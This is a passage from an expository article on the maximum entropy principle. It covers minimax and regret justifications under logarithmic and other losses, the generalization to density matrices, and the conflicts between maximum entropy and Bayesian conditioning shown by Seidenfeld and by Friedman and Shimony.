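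H(p) + D(p‖p*) ≤ H(p*).

The left-hand side is the expected loss of the forecast p* when the truth is p. This loss therefore never exceeds the maximum entropy, but it may now be lower for some candidates. For example, if the die's expected score is only known to be at least 4.5, the expected loss of p* is 1.614 nats if the mean is 4.5 and 1.428 nats if it is 5.

The result can fail if the set of candidate distributions is not convex. Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the forecaster doesn't know which. Both candidates have an entropy of 0.325 nats, so this is the maximin value. But a forecaster who chooses 0.9 has an expected loss of 2.083 if the true probability is 0.1. The best worst-case forecast is 0.5, even though the forecaster knows that this is not the true probability, and its expected loss is 0.693 in either case.

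The gap closes if Nature may toss a fair coin to choose between the two coins. The probability of heads is then 0.5, and this mixture joins the set of candidates. Adding mixtures to the set does not change the forecaster's worst-case expected loss, because the expected loss under a mixture is an average of the expected losses under its parts. The minimax forecast is therefore always the maximum entropy distribution of the enlarged set. Maximising entropy over the original two coins gives a tie, and forecasting with either one could lead to a large loss.

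A set that excludes part of its boundary causes a milder problem. If the expected score is known to be strictly greater than 4.5, no distribution in the set has the greatest entropy, because a mean closer to 4.5 always allows slightly higher entropy. The best forecast is the maximum entropy distribution for a mean of exactly 4.5, which lies just outside the set.

When there are infinitely many outcomes, the gap can be wider. Topsøe discusses a physical system, first studied by Roman Ingarden and Kazimierz Urbanik, whose states i = 1, 2, 3, … have energy log(i + 2) + 3 log log(i + 2). If the mean energy has to be above about 2.99, there is no maximum entropy distribution. The distributions that meet this condition can have entropies arbitrarily close to a limit, but none reaches it, so Nature has no best strategy. The forecaster still has one, which is to name a distribution with a mean energy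 of about 2.99, even though the true mean is higher.

For a continuous quantity, the forecaster names a density, which gives probability per unit of length. The standard normal density gives a loss of ½ log 2π + x²/2, which averages 1.419 nats under every distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Grünwald and Dawid show that the forecaster must choose the density carefully. Halving the normal density at the two points x = 1 and x = −1 does not change the probability of any interval. But if Nature puts half of the probability on each of those points, the average loss is log 2 higher, so the altered density is no longer minimax even though it describes the same distribution.

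### How the result became known

Topsøe, a mathematician at the University of Copenhagen, first published the game in a 1978 article in Danish, which is cited in his *Game Theoretical Equilibrium, Maximum Entropy and Minimum Information Discrimination* (1993). His 1979 paper in English describes an observer of a physical system who has to transmit the results of repeated observations. The observer chooses a code, and Nature chooses a distribution consistent with the way the system was prepared. Topsøe thought the main novelty of his results was the game-theoretic point of view.

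E. Pfaffelhuber had found the connection independently in 1977. Neither work attracted much attention, and Topsøe (2014), in *A Quantitative Theory of Cognition with Applications*, says that he learned of Pfaffelhuber's work only about 15 years earlier. He had hoped to discuss the game with Jaynes at a conference in Paris in 1993, but Jaynes was too ill to attend. Topsøe regretted that Jaynes never took these arguments into account, because he thought they supported Jaynes's theory.

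The statistician Peter Walley covered the result in a 1991 book, and Grünwald wrote about it from 1998 on. In a 2004 paper, Grünwald and Dawid extended it to arbitrary loss functions, but wrote that the original result "does not appear to be widely known". The result is now part of machine learning theory. Balsubramani lists three equivalent ways to fit a model: minimising the worst-case logarithmic loss, minimising the ordinary logarithmic loss within an exponential family, and maximising the probability of the observations. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) sets up the game for matrices instead of probability distributions.

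Grünwald and Dawid offered the theorem as a rationale for maximising entropy that "some may find attractive". They took no side on whether it justifies doing so, and warned that minimax reasoning has its own problems.

### Samples with a fixed average

The theorem concerns an expected score, not the average of a record of tosses. Grünwald's 2008 paper analysed a game in which Nature chooses the record and can pick any sequence that averages exactly 4.5. The forecaster assigns probabilities to whole sequences and incurs the logarithmic loss, or code length, of the one Nature picks. This version doesn't require the tosses to have true probabilities.

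If the forecaster knows the number of tosses, the best strategy is to give equal probability to every sequence with the right average. For 1,000 tosses, this takes about 2,321 bits. The maximum entropy distribution takes 2,328 bits for any of these sequences, only 7 more than the best strategy.

The strategy of equal probabilities gives probability zero to every sequence of 1,000 tosses that doesn't average exactly 4.5, so it can't encode a record with a total of 4,501. It also fails if the record is longer than expected, since the first 1,000 tosses needn't average 4.5 even if the whole record does.

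Grünwald therefore considered a forecaster who doesn't know the number of tosses. The maximum entropy distribution then has the smallest worst-case code length per toss. It uses exactly 2.328 bits per toss for every sequence with the right average, whatever the length. The number of such sequences limits how much shorter another code can be on all of them at once. For N tosses, the saving is at most about ½ log₂ N bits, plus a constant. Divided by N, this saving goes to zero, so no code can stay below 2.328 bits per toss at every length.

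With one or two constraints, no code has a shorter total length than the maximum entropy code on every long sequence that meets the constraints. With three or more, such codes exist, and some are shorter on sequences of every length.

The number three comes from comparing the maximum entropy code with a rival code, which first gives the length of the record and then picks out the record among the sequences of that length that meet the constraints. Each constraint makes these sequences rarer, which saves the rival code about ½ log₂ N bits relative to the maximum entropy code. Specifying the length takes slightly more than log₂ N bits. One constraint saves too little to offset this, and two save almost enough. Three save about 1.5 log₂ N bits, so the rival code is shorter for long records, and Grünwald shows how to modify it so that it is also shorter for short ones.

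This calculation covers only one kind of rival. To rule out all the others for one or two constraints, Grünwald uses a random walk. If a die follows the maximum entropy distribution, the difference between the running total and 4.5 times the number of tosses is a random walk. With k constraints there are k such differences, which together form a random walk in k dimensions. In one or two dimensions the walk is certain to return to its starting point infinitely often, and at each return the tosses so far meet the constraints exactly. In three or more dimensions the walk eventually leaves its starting point for good.

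Now suppose another code gave a shorter description than the maximum entropy code for every such record. One could modify it to save at least a fixed amount each time, and restart it at every return. In one or two dimensions, the savings would add up without limit. But the tosses follow the maximum entropy distribution, and the probability of saving K bits or more relative to the code for the true distribution is at most 2^(−K). So no such code can exist.

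Grünwald concluded that, with three or more constraints, his result challenges the game-theoretic case for maximum entropy "to some extent". The challenge is small in practice, because the reduction in loss grows only as the logarithm of the record's length and amounts to a few bits in a record of thousands. The forecaster must also be certain that the record will match the stated averages exactly. For the loaded die, which has a single constraint, the maximum entropy distribution keeps both guarantees.

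## Other loss functions and the choice of a worst-case standard

The minimax theorem gives a forecaster a reason to maximise Shannon's entropy only if the forecaster faces logarithmic loss and wants the smallest worst-case expected loss. Many people who need probabilities for a die meet neither condition. Changing the loss function or the worst-case standard can change the recommended distribution, even when the information about the die stays the same.

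### Generalized entropy

Grünwald and Dawid extended the theorem to decisions of any kind. A decision maker chooses an act a, an outcome x occurs, and the loss is L(x, a). The act can be a forecast, but also a guess, a bet or a choice of treatment. The generalized entropy of a distribution p is the smallest expected loss achievable by someone who knows p:

H(p) = min over a of Σ p(x) L(x, a).

Under logarithmic loss the best act is to name p itself, and H(p) is Shannon's entropy. Other losses give other entropies, but all of them are concave, meaning that the entropy of a mixture of two distributions is never below the weighted average of their entropies. This is because choosing one act for the mixture gives an expected loss at least as high as choosing an act after learning which distribution applies.

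As before, Nature chooses p from the candidates that meet the constraints. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, the loss is bounded, and the set of candidates is convex and includes its boundary. Grünwald and Dawid show that the minimax value then equals the greatest generalized entropy of any candidate. If there are also finitely many acts and the decision maker may choose among them at random, a minimax decision exists and is a best response to the candidate with the greatest generalized entropy. Logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so it needs separate theorems.

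When the constraints fix the averages of certain quantities, there is often a simpler way to find the minimax decision. If a best response to some candidate has a loss that is a linear function of those quantities, its expected loss is the same under every candidate. The earlier proof for logarithmic loss then still works, so this best response is the minimax decision.

### The die under the Brier score

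In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts by their squared errors. The result counts as 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for each of the others, and the forecaster's loss is the sum of the squared differences from the forecast:

S(x, q) = 1 − 2q(x) + Σ q(y)².

This loss is 0 for a certain and correct forecast and 2 for a certain and wrong one. If the truth is p, the expected loss of naming q is

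1 − Σ p(x)² + Σ (p(x) − q(x))².

The expected Brier score is smallest when the forecast q equals the true distribution p, so a forecaster does best by reporting the probabilities they believe, as with logarithmic loss. The generalized entropy is 1 − Σ p², so maximising it means choosing the distribution with the smallest sum of squared probabilities.

To find the minimax forecast for the loaded die, we look for a forecast whose loss is linear in the score. Since the loss for face i is a constant minus 2q(i), the forecast itself must be linear in i. Write q(i) = 1/6 + b(i − 3.5), which sums to 1 for any b. Its mean is 3.5 + 17.5b, so a mean of 4.5 requires b = 1/17.5 ≈ 0.057. The result is the straight-line distribution,

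0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252, 0.310.

The losses for faces 1 to 6 are 1.176, 1.062, 0.948, 0.833, 0.719 and 0.605. They fall by equal steps, so the expected loss is 0.776 for every die with a mean of 4.5.

Under this score the maximum entropy forecast does worse than the other forecast, which reverses their ranking under logarithmic loss. Its expected loss is 0.709 on a die that lands on 1 with probability 30% and otherwise on 6, but 0.823 on a die that lands on 4 or 5 with equal probability.

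The Brier score depends on how a forecaster spread probability over the outcomes that did not occur, and the logarithmic score does not. Suppose a die lands on 6 and two forecasters had each given that face a probability of 0.35. One had spread the other 0.65 evenly over the remaining faces, and the other had put all of it on 1. Both have a logarithmic loss of 1.050 nats, but their Brier losses are 0.507 and 0.845. A sender who wants to keep a message short has no reason to care about the codewords for faces that did not come up. A weather service comparing its forecasters might prefer to penalise the one who gave a high probability to a single wrong outcome.

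The Brier score also penalizes false certainty only mildly. If the expected roll is 5 instead of 4.5, probabilities on a straight line across all six faces would have to be negative for a 1. The minimax forecast for faces 1 to 6 is then 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4. It gives 1s and 2s zero probability, although the constraint allows up to 20% 1s or 25% 2s. If a 1 or 2 does come up, the Brier loss is 1.3, while the logarithmic loss would be infinite.

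With two dice, adding an unrelated die changed the sum-of-squares rule's estimate for the first, and in the game this change depends on the loss. If the forecaster's loss is the sum of separate Brier scores for the two dice, the minimax forecast is the straight-line distribution for each. The estimates change only when the forecaster must give probabilities for all 36 pairs and receives a single Brier score for the pair, which is a different decision problem. This sensitivity is a defect in a rule of inference, but a decision maker should expect the best act to depend on the loss.

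### Guessing the face

Suppose now that the reasoner only has to guess which face comes up, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a correct one. Someone who knows p guesses the most probable face, so the generalized entropy is 1 minus the largest probability. Nature wants the largest probability to be as small as possible. If no face may have a probability above 1/4, the highest mean score comes from putting 1/4 on each of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and this mean is exactly 4.5. With any lower limit the mean would fall short. Nature's best choice is therefore

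0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25,

and nobody can guess this die correctly more than a quarter of the time.

The guesser can secure a quarter by choosing the guess at random with probabilities

0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4.

The probability of guessing face i is (i − 2)/10 for faces 2 to 6 and 0 for face 1, which is higher than the −0.1 the formula would give. The chance of a correct guess is therefore at least (4.5 − 2)/10 = 1/4 for every die with a mean of 4.5.

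Another minimax guess is to choose 4, 5 and 6 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. It also guarantees a 1/4 chance of being right, since the probability of choosing each of these numbers i is (i − 3)/6. It does better than the first guess on any die that sometimes lands on 1 or 2, and equally well on all others. The two guesses are still equally good by the minimax standard, which depends only on the worst case.

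Knowing Nature's best choice is also not enough to find a good decision here. That choice is a die that lands equally often on 3, 4, 5 and 6. No guess does better against it than always guessing 6, but this guess is never right on a die that lands only on 4 and 5. Grünwald and Dawid warn that with this loss one has to choose carefully among the best responses to the distribution with the greatest generalized entropy. Someone who adopted the usual maximum entropy distribution and guessed its most probable face would also say 6 every time, expecting to be right 35% of the time but with no guarantee of ever being right.

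### A different distribution for each loss

Shannon's entropy and the generalized entropy can even rank the candidates in opposite orders. Suppose the reasoner must name a number and loses the square of its distance from the score. Someone who knows p names the mean, and the expected loss is the variance. Among the dice with a mean of 4.5, the one with the greatest variance lands on 1 with probability 30% and on 6 with probability 70%. This die had the lowest Shannon entropy of the five candidates in the first table for the die.

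| Loss | Generalized entropy | Nature's choice for faces 1 to 6 | Minimax decision | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Shannon's entropy | 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240, 0.347 | Forecast the same distribution | 1.614 |
| Brier score | 1 − Σ p² | 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252, 0.310 | Forecast the same distribution | 0.776 |
| 1 for a wrong guess | 1 − largest p | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Guess at random, for example with 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.75 |
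| Squared distance from a named number | Variance | 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.7 | Name 4.5 | 5.25 |

Using logarithmic loss is a substantial assumption in the minimax argument. Grünwald and Dawid note that, under mild conditions, every concave function of p is the generalized entropy for some loss. The loss for outcome x is the height of the function's tangent plane at q, measured at the point where x is certain. For Shannon's entropy this height is −log q(x), and for 1 − Σ p² it is the Brier score. The Tsallis entropies are also concave, so for each of them there is a loss that makes maximising it the cautious choice.

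This is awkward for Jaynes, who wanted one distribution that people with the same information could use in all their decisions. The minimax argument doesn't provide one, because the cautious reasoning behind the distribution doesn't carry over to other decisions made with it. Suppose a bet with a stake of 1 pays 6 if the next toss is a 6. Under the maximum entropy distribution the bet is excellent, since it returns 2.08 on average. By the minimax standard one should refuse it, because the die may never land on 6.

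### Worst-case regret

A reasoner can also keep logarithmic loss and change the meaning of "worst case". Consider a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 1/2 and 1. The maximum entropy distribution and the minimax decision both give heads a probability of 1/2, with an expected loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. The answer would be the same if nothing were known about the coin, so learning that it never favours tails makes no difference.

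A fair coin is hard for everybody to predict. Even a forecaster who knows that the coin is fair has a loss of 0.693, while one who knows that a coin always lands on heads has none. Worst-case loss includes both the unavoidable loss and the loss from ignorance. Regret includes only the latter, which is the expected loss beyond that of someone who knew the true distribution. For logarithmic loss, regret equals the relative entropy D(p‖q).

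To find the forecast q with the smallest worst-case regret, we need only check the two extreme coins, because D(p‖q) is a convex function of p and so is greatest at an end of the range. If the coin always lands on heads, the regret is −log q. If it is fair, the regret is −½ log(4q(1 − q)). Raising q lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the best forecast makes them equal:

q² = 4q(1 − q), which gives q = 4/5.

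The worst-case regret is then log(5/4) = 0.223 nats. The table compares this forecast with the minimax forecast and with 3/4, the average if all the possible coins are equally likely.

| Forecast for heads | Loss (and regret) if the chance is 1/2 | If the chance is 3/4 | If the chance is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.693 (0) | 0.693 (0.131) | 0.693 (0.693) |
| 3/4 | 0.837 (0.144) | 0.562 (0) | 0.288 (0.288) |
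| 4/5 | 0.916 (0.223) | 0.570 (0.007) | 0.223 (0.223) |

Grünwald and Dawid treat regret by turning it into the loss of a new game, in which Nature chooses a probability for each possible coin. The generalized entropy in this game is the expected value of learning which coin it is, measured by how much the knowledge reduces the expected loss on the toss. For logarithmic loss this is the mutual information between the coin and the toss. Nature's best strategy here is to use the coin that always lands on heads with probability 0.6 and the fair coin with probability 0.4. The overall chance of heads is then 0.8, and the mutual information is

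H(0.8) − 0.4 × log 2 = 0.500 − 0.277 = 0.223 nats,

the same as the worst-case regret.

This equality is an instance of the redundancy-capacity theorem of information theory. Redundancy is the extra length of a code designed without knowledge of the source, compared with the best code for the true source. In the corresponding channel, a sender communicates by choosing a coin, and the receiver sees only the result of a toss. Its capacity is the greatest possible mutual information, about 0.32 bits per toss, which by the theorem equals the smallest worst-case redundancy. If the possible coins are hard to tell apart from their tosses, one code can serve for all of them with little extra length. Grünwald and Dawid proved a version of the theorem for general loss functions.

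Nature's strategy in the example uses only two of the infinitely many coins, and Grünwald and Dawid show that this is typical. In regular problems, though, the strategy approaches a smooth distribution, the Jeffreys prior, as the number of tosses grows. Many Bayesian statisticians already use this prior when they have no particular opinion about a parameter. Regret therefore leads to a different account of what it means to be noncommittal than maximum entropy does.

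Regret changes the answer for the loaded die as well. The forecast with the smallest worst-case regret is about

0.058, 0.071, 0.097, 0.170, 0.291, 0.312.

The forecast chosen by the regret standard has a regret of at most 1.057 nats on any die with a mean of 4.5. The maximum entropy forecast can have a regret of 1.237 nats, which happens if the die lands on 5 seven times in eight and otherwise on 1, but its worst-case loss is lower, at 1.614 nats against 1.750. For the bet on a 6, with stakes of up to 1 allowed, the best stake under the regret standard is 0.76. At this stake, the regret from betting on a die that never lands on 6 is equal to the regret from staking less than 1 on a die that lands on 6 70% of the time.

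The choice between minimising worst-case loss and minimising regret depends on the purpose, and the information about the coin or the die is not enough to make it. An engineer who has to buy enough capacity for the longest messages cares about total length, and should minimise worst-case loss. A forecaster whose superiors will compare the forecasts with those of a better-informed rival has reason to minimise regret.

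### Objections to worst-case reasoning

Minimax decisions make sense against an opponent who gains from our losses and so looks for our weak points. Nature is not such an opponent in the model Grünwald and Dawid use, because it takes no account of the decision maker's act. Nothing suggests that dice manufacturers prefer distributions that are hard to forecast, either, so the game gives no reason to expect the die to follow the maximum entropy distribution.

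A defender can answer that the guarantee holds, and is useful, even without a hostile opponent. The maximum entropy forecast for the loaded die has the same expected loss whichever candidate distribution is true. This explains why someone might value the guarantee, but not why it should outweigh everything else. Jaynes claimed that his principle gave the best estimates the information allowed, and did not present it as a form of caution.

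Bayesian statisticians object more generally that worst-case reasoning ignores how plausible the worst case is. Grünwald and Dawid refer to a 1985 textbook by the statistician James Berger for the problems of minimax methods. A later paper, *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis* (Bayarri and Berger, 2004), gives an example of excessive caution in which a scientist wants to estimate the average number of events per observation and must decide how many observations to make. With the paper's loss function, the expected loss is √θ/n, where θ is the unknown average and n is the number of observations.

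A scientist who wants the expected loss to be at most 0.1 needs n = 10√θ observations, which depends on θ, the number the study is meant to find. The scientist could plan for the largest possible value of θ. If that is 100, the study needs 100 observations. But if the scientist thinks values near 4 are much more likely, so that the average of √θ over all the possibilities is about 2, then 20 observations would keep the average expected loss to 0.1. Bayarri and Berger call the worst-case choice "needlessly conservative". They also reject relying on a single best guess for θ, and recommend averaging over a prior distribution.

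This criticism applies to some extent to the forecast of 1/2 for the coin that never favours tails, but less to the maximum entropy forecast for a die with a known mean. The scientist's worst case is a single extreme value of θ, whereas the forecaster's loss on the die is the same for every candidate distribution, so no improbable case determines it. That loss need not be low, however. A Bayesian with a definite opinion about how manufacturers load dice can expect to do better, and will see no reason to use the maximum entropy forecast instead.

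A Bayesian with no definite opinion is in a harder position, because the recommended alternative requires a prior they do not have. Worst-case methods are most attractive in this situation, which is the one the maximum entropy principle was meant for. Grünwald and Dawid do not argue for or against using either, but they note that the generalized rule has the same conflict with Bayesian updating as maximum entropy does.

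### Logarithmic loss as the default

The philosophers Jürgen Landes and Jon Williamson defend both the worst-case standard and logarithmic loss. In *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2013), they argue that a person with no particular information about the loss should assume by default that it is logarithmic.

Their conditions on a default loss are roughly that it is zero for full belief in the truth, that it grows as that belief falls, that it depends only on the degree of belief in what turned out to be true, and that losses on unrelated subjects add up. If φ(b) is the loss for believing the truth to degree b, the last condition requires φ(ab) = φ(a) + φ(b), because someone who believes two unrelated propositions to degrees a and b believes their conjunction to degree ab. Only multiples of −log b satisfy all the conditions.

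The condition that the loss depends only on the degree of belief in the truth excludes the Brier score, which also depends on the probabilities given to outcomes that did not happen. The condition on unrelated subjects is close to the strong form of system independence in Shore and Johnson's axioms, but it applies to losses instead of beliefs. This makes it easier to accept, since losses from separate mistakes often add up. But a person who doesn't know the loss function has no evidence that it is additive either. And if the decision turns out to be guessing the face of the die, the beliefs formed under the default loss lead to guessing 6 every time, and the worst-case guarantee doesn't cover that guess.

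Besides defending logarithmic loss, Landes and Williamson wanted to derive all three requirements of objective Bayesianism, the view they support, from worst-case expected loss. These requirements are that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, fit the evidence about physical chances, and otherwise be as even as possible. Philosophers usually argue for each requirement separately. Someone whose beliefs violate the laws of probability can be led into bets that are certain to lose money, and someone who repeatedly bets at odds that differ from the known chances will lose in the long run. The argument for evenness has rested on the minimax theorem for logarithmic loss.

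Landes and Williamson do not assume that beliefs are probabilities. A person assigns a non-negative number to every proposition, or set of outcomes. When a die is rolled, for instance, the number for "even" need not be the sum of the numbers for 2, 4 and 6. They show that beliefs that minimise worst-case expected loss are probabilities and lie within the set of chances that the evidence allows, including mixtures of those chances. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, a belief of 0.5 fits the evidence, and this is also the minimax forecast.

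Landes and Williamson's argument depends partly on the scale on which they measure belief. Someone who believes "even" to degree 0.6 and "odd" to degree 0.3 can lower the loss for either outcome by raising the corresponding number. Believing both to degree 0.6 would give a lower loss than believing both to degree 0.5, so minimizing the loss alone would favor excessive belief. Landes and Williamson exclude this by rescaling beliefs so that degrees of belief in mutually exclusive alternatives never add up to more than 1. They regard the scale as a convention, but without it the argument would not lead to probabilities.

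The argument also needs a broader notion of entropy. Suppose a person gives the six faces of the loaded die their maximum entropy probabilities, which add up to 0.592 for 2, 4 and 6, but believes "even" to degree 0.5. A score that depends only on the person's belief in the face that came up doesn't penalise this mismatch. Landes and Williamson therefore score beliefs on every way of dividing the outcomes into exclusive alternatives, and weight each division. Minimising the worst-case expected loss then amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the divisions' entropies. Shannon's entropy is the special case in which only the division into single outcomes has any weight.

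Different weights on the divisions of the states can give different answers. In one example, four possible states have probabilities p₁ to p₄, and the evidence requires that p₄ = 0 and p₁ + 2.75p₂ + 7.1p₃ = 1.7. Shannon's entropy is greatest when the first three probabilities are about 0.682, 0.285 and 0.033. If every division into two alternatives gets equal weight and all other divisions get none, those probabilities are about 0.648, 0.333 and 0.019. Minimizing worst-case loss does not by itself determine which weights to use.

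To recover the usual principle, Landes and Williamson add a requirement of language invariance, which says that the result should not depend on the language used to express the propositions. They then justify maximizing Shannon's entropy as a limit of maximizing the broader entropies. Their derivation has three premises that a critic can reject: the default loss, the worst-case standard and language invariance. It also assumes that a degree of belief is a single number, which supporters of imprecise probabilities deny. But it does show that someone who accepts these premises doesn't need separate arguments that degrees of belief should be probabilities and that they should fit the evidence.

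Williamson has since developed the approach into a logic for reasoning about general statements, such as "every raven is black". With such statements there may be no single distribution with the greatest entropy, so he replaces the principle with one of maximal entropy.

### A claim of Bayes optimality

*The Relation of Bias with Risk in Empirically Constrained Inferences* (Sakthivadivel, 2025) describes maximum entropy as a "universally Bayes optimal decision rule". A decision is Bayes optimal if it has the smallest expected loss under the true probabilities. The paper's theorem seems to give maximum entropy a stronger standing in decision theory, without relying on the worst case.

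A classifier is a rule that assigns a label y to each observation x. Someone has measured the classifier's average error and wants to infer how probable each label is. The average error acts as a constraint, like the mean score of the die. For example, if the label is a number and the known error is the mean squared distance from the classifier's prediction, the maximum entropy distribution is a normal curve centred on that prediction. The average loss is therefore a piece of evidence here, whereas in Grünwald and Dawid's game the loss function measures how bad a forecast is.

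The proof applies the conditional limit theorem to the labels, taking the average error as the known average and assuming an infinite number of samples. Sakthivadivel's theorem states that the procedure is Bayes optimal if and only if relative entropy measures the error of the inferred distribution. Someone who prefers the Brier score for comparing distributions can therefore accept the theorem and still reject the maximum entropy answer.

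The word "universally" therefore applies to the many possible losses for the classifier but not to the choice of measure for the inferred distribution. Sakthivadivel also assumes that the classifier's loss is smooth and convex, that the solution is unique, and that the true distribution is available for training, which amounts to an infinite sample. This last assumption raises the questions about counting sequences again, because the limit theorem depends on independent draws from the reference distribution.

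### From distributions to matrices

The minimax theorem extends to density matrices, which physicists use to describe quantum states. A density matrix is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to 1. Its von Neumann entropy is Shannon's entropy of those eigenvalues. In *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle*, Youqi Wu and Farzan Farnia let Nature choose a density matrix ρ from a set that fits the evidence, and the decision maker chooses another, σ. The loss is −Tr(ρ log σ), where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. When σ = ρ, this loss is the von Neumann entropy of ρ, and any other σ adds a quantum version of relative entropy to it.

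The minimax decision is again to choose the matrix with the greatest entropy. Wu and Farnia prove this for finite matrices and closed, convex sets of candidates. They also require every eigenvalue to be above some small positive number, which keeps the loss finite. Their general theorem covers any continuous loss that is linear in Nature's choice and convex in the decision maker's, so they can replace von Neumann entropy with other entropies, as Grünwald and Dawid did with Shannon entropy.

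Their applications come from machine learning, where a matrix often records how similar the items in a collection are to one another. If each item has a similarity of 1 to itself, dividing such a matrix by the number of items gives a density matrix. Suppose the second of three pictures has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the others, but nobody has compared the first with the third. The missing similarity must lie between 0.28 and 1 for the eigenvalues to be non-negative. Maximising von Neumann entropy gives a value of about 0.44.

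Wu and Farnia describe the completed matrix as the one that adds no structure beyond what the observations require, but the minimax guarantee holds only when the loss is −Tr(ρ log σ). People who complete a table of similarities usually want to sort or group the pictures correctly, and the value 0.44 has no worst-case guarantee for that task.

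## Conflict with Bayesian conditioning

Maximum entropy agrees with Bayesian conditioning when the information consists only of events. When the information includes expected values, the two methods can disagree, as Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony showed in 1971 and Teddy Seidenfeld in more detail in 1986. Caticha and Giffin nevertheless call the methods "completely compatible". They see maximum entropy as a wider form of Bayesian updating because it accepts expected values as well as events, and so covers cases that conditioning cannot.

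### Learning that an event occurred

Toda (2011), in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, derives conditioning from relative entropy in a few lines. Suppose that a person with probabilities p learns that event B occurred. The new probabilities q must be zero outside B, and otherwise they should depart from p as little as possible. Minimising Σ q log(q/p) with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the total gives

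log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 + λ = 0

for every outcome x in B. The ratio q/p is therefore the same for all these outcomes, which means that the person rules out the others and rescales the rest.

Toda's derivation starts from p and adds only the new event as a constraint. Jaynes's original rule starts afresh each time and maximises entropy subject to everything known, old and new. Seidenfeld's first result is that this rule agrees with conditioning if the old probabilities, once conditioned on the event, still meet all the old constraints. Williamson (2009) states the other conditions in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*. The person must already have had a probability for the event, the event must be consistent with what they knew, and learning it must tell them only that it occurred.

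When the constraints fix expected values, the proof uses Shannon's staging condition. Let P be the old maximum entropy distribution and e the event. Suppose some distribution R, which gives e probability 1 and meets the old constraints, had more entropy than P conditioned on e. We could then change P only within e, dividing the probability there according to R and leaving P(e) the same. The new distribution would have the same expected values as P, so it would meet the old constraints. By the staging condition, its entropy would exceed that of P by P(e) times the difference between the entropies of R and the conditioned P. But P has the greatest entropy of any distribution that meets the old constraints, so R cannot exist.

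The condition always holds if a person has learned only that certain events occurred. For example, someone who knows that a die roll was not a 6 and then learns that it was odd still gives 6 a probability of zero after conditioning. Conditioning and maximum entropy both give 1/3 to each of 1, 3 and 5.

### The odd roll

Seidenfeld's example of a clash is a die with an expected score of 3.5. Maximising entropy gives every face 1/6. Now the person learns that the roll was odd. Conditioning gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each, but the expected score is then 3, which violates the constraint. If the constraint stays in force, maximising entropy gives

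0.216, 0.318, 0.466

for 1, 3 and 5. If the roll was even, the answer is the mirror image, with 0.466 for 2, 0.318 for 4 and 0.216 for 6.

The person knew beforehand that the roll would be odd or even, with equal probability. The average of the two possible answers, for faces 1 to 6, is

0.108, 0.233, 0.159, 0.159, 0.233, 0.108,

and not 1/6 for each face. In particular, the probability of "1 or 6" starts at 1/3 and falls to 0.216 whichever answer comes. A bookmaker can profit from this. Before the roll, the bookmaker sells the person a ticket that pays 1 if the score is 1 or 6, at the apparently fair price of 0.333. After announcing whether the roll was odd or even, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 0.216. The person loses 0.117 in either case.

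Conditioning avoids this loss because it obeys the law of total probability. The probabilities that A would have after each possible piece of evidence, weighted by how probable that evidence is, must average to A's present probability, P(A).

### The Friedman–Shimony theorem

One could blame the conflict in Seidenfeld's example on the decision to keep the constraint after learning about the roll. Friedman and Shimony's theorem is not open to this objection, because the only new information in it is the expected value.

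A three-sided die with faces 1, 2 and 3 is enough to prove it. With no information, maximum entropy gives each face 1/3. If the person then learns the expected score, the probabilities become proportional to x, x² and x³ for some positive number x, and the probability of the middle face is

x²/(x + x² + x³) = 1/(1/x + 1 + x).

Since x + 1/x is at least 2, and equals 2 only when x = 1, this probability is at most 1/3. It equals 1/3 only when the expected score is 2. For an expected score of 2.5, the three probabilities are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. For 1.5, they are the same values in reverse order.

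If learning the expected score is a case of conditioning, the possible later probabilities of the middle face must average to its present probability, 1/3. None of them is above 1/3, so they can average 1/3 only if the person gives no probability to lower values. The person must therefore be certain, before any evidence arrives, that the expected score will be 2.

Friedman (1973) argued in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* that evidence about the expected score can lower the probability of the middle face but never raise it, so 1/3 was too high to begin with unless the person is sure that it won't fall. For example, someone who thinks the expected score is 2 with probability 1/2, and 1.5 or 2.5 with probability 1/4 each, should start with probabilities of about 0.350, 0.300 and 0.350 for the three faces.

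The same thing happens with six faces. Under the maximum entropy rule, the probability of "3 or 4" is 1/3 when the expected score is 3.5 and lower for any other expected score, such as 0.279 for 4.5. Shimony's *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973) extended the proof to any three or more distinct values. For a given multiplier, the probability of an outcome is an exponential function of its value, so its graph curves upward unless the multiplier is zero, when it is flat. An average of these curves also curves upward unless all the weight is on the flat one, and a curve that bends upward cannot give three outcomes the same probability. With only two outcomes there is no conflict, because the expected value determines both probabilities.

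Defenders of Jaynes replied quickly. In 1972 Tribus and Motroni argued in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"* that the result shows consistency with Bayes' equation, not a contradiction. They said that "the expected value is the middle one" and "I have no reason to prefer any value" lead to the same distribution because they amount to the same statement. Friedman answered that the first gives precise positive information and the second gives none. Two other defenders, Gage and Hestenes, noted that the person's own distribution has the middle value as its mean, and inferred that the person is certain that the expected value is the middle one. This inference is invalid, because someone who knows that a coin is bent, but not which way, can give heads a probability of 1/2 while being sure that the coin's real chance of heads is something else.

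Friedman also considered weaker evidence, that the expected value lies somewhere in an interval. The rule then uses the point in the interval closest to the middle value, so the probability of the middle face still cannot rise.

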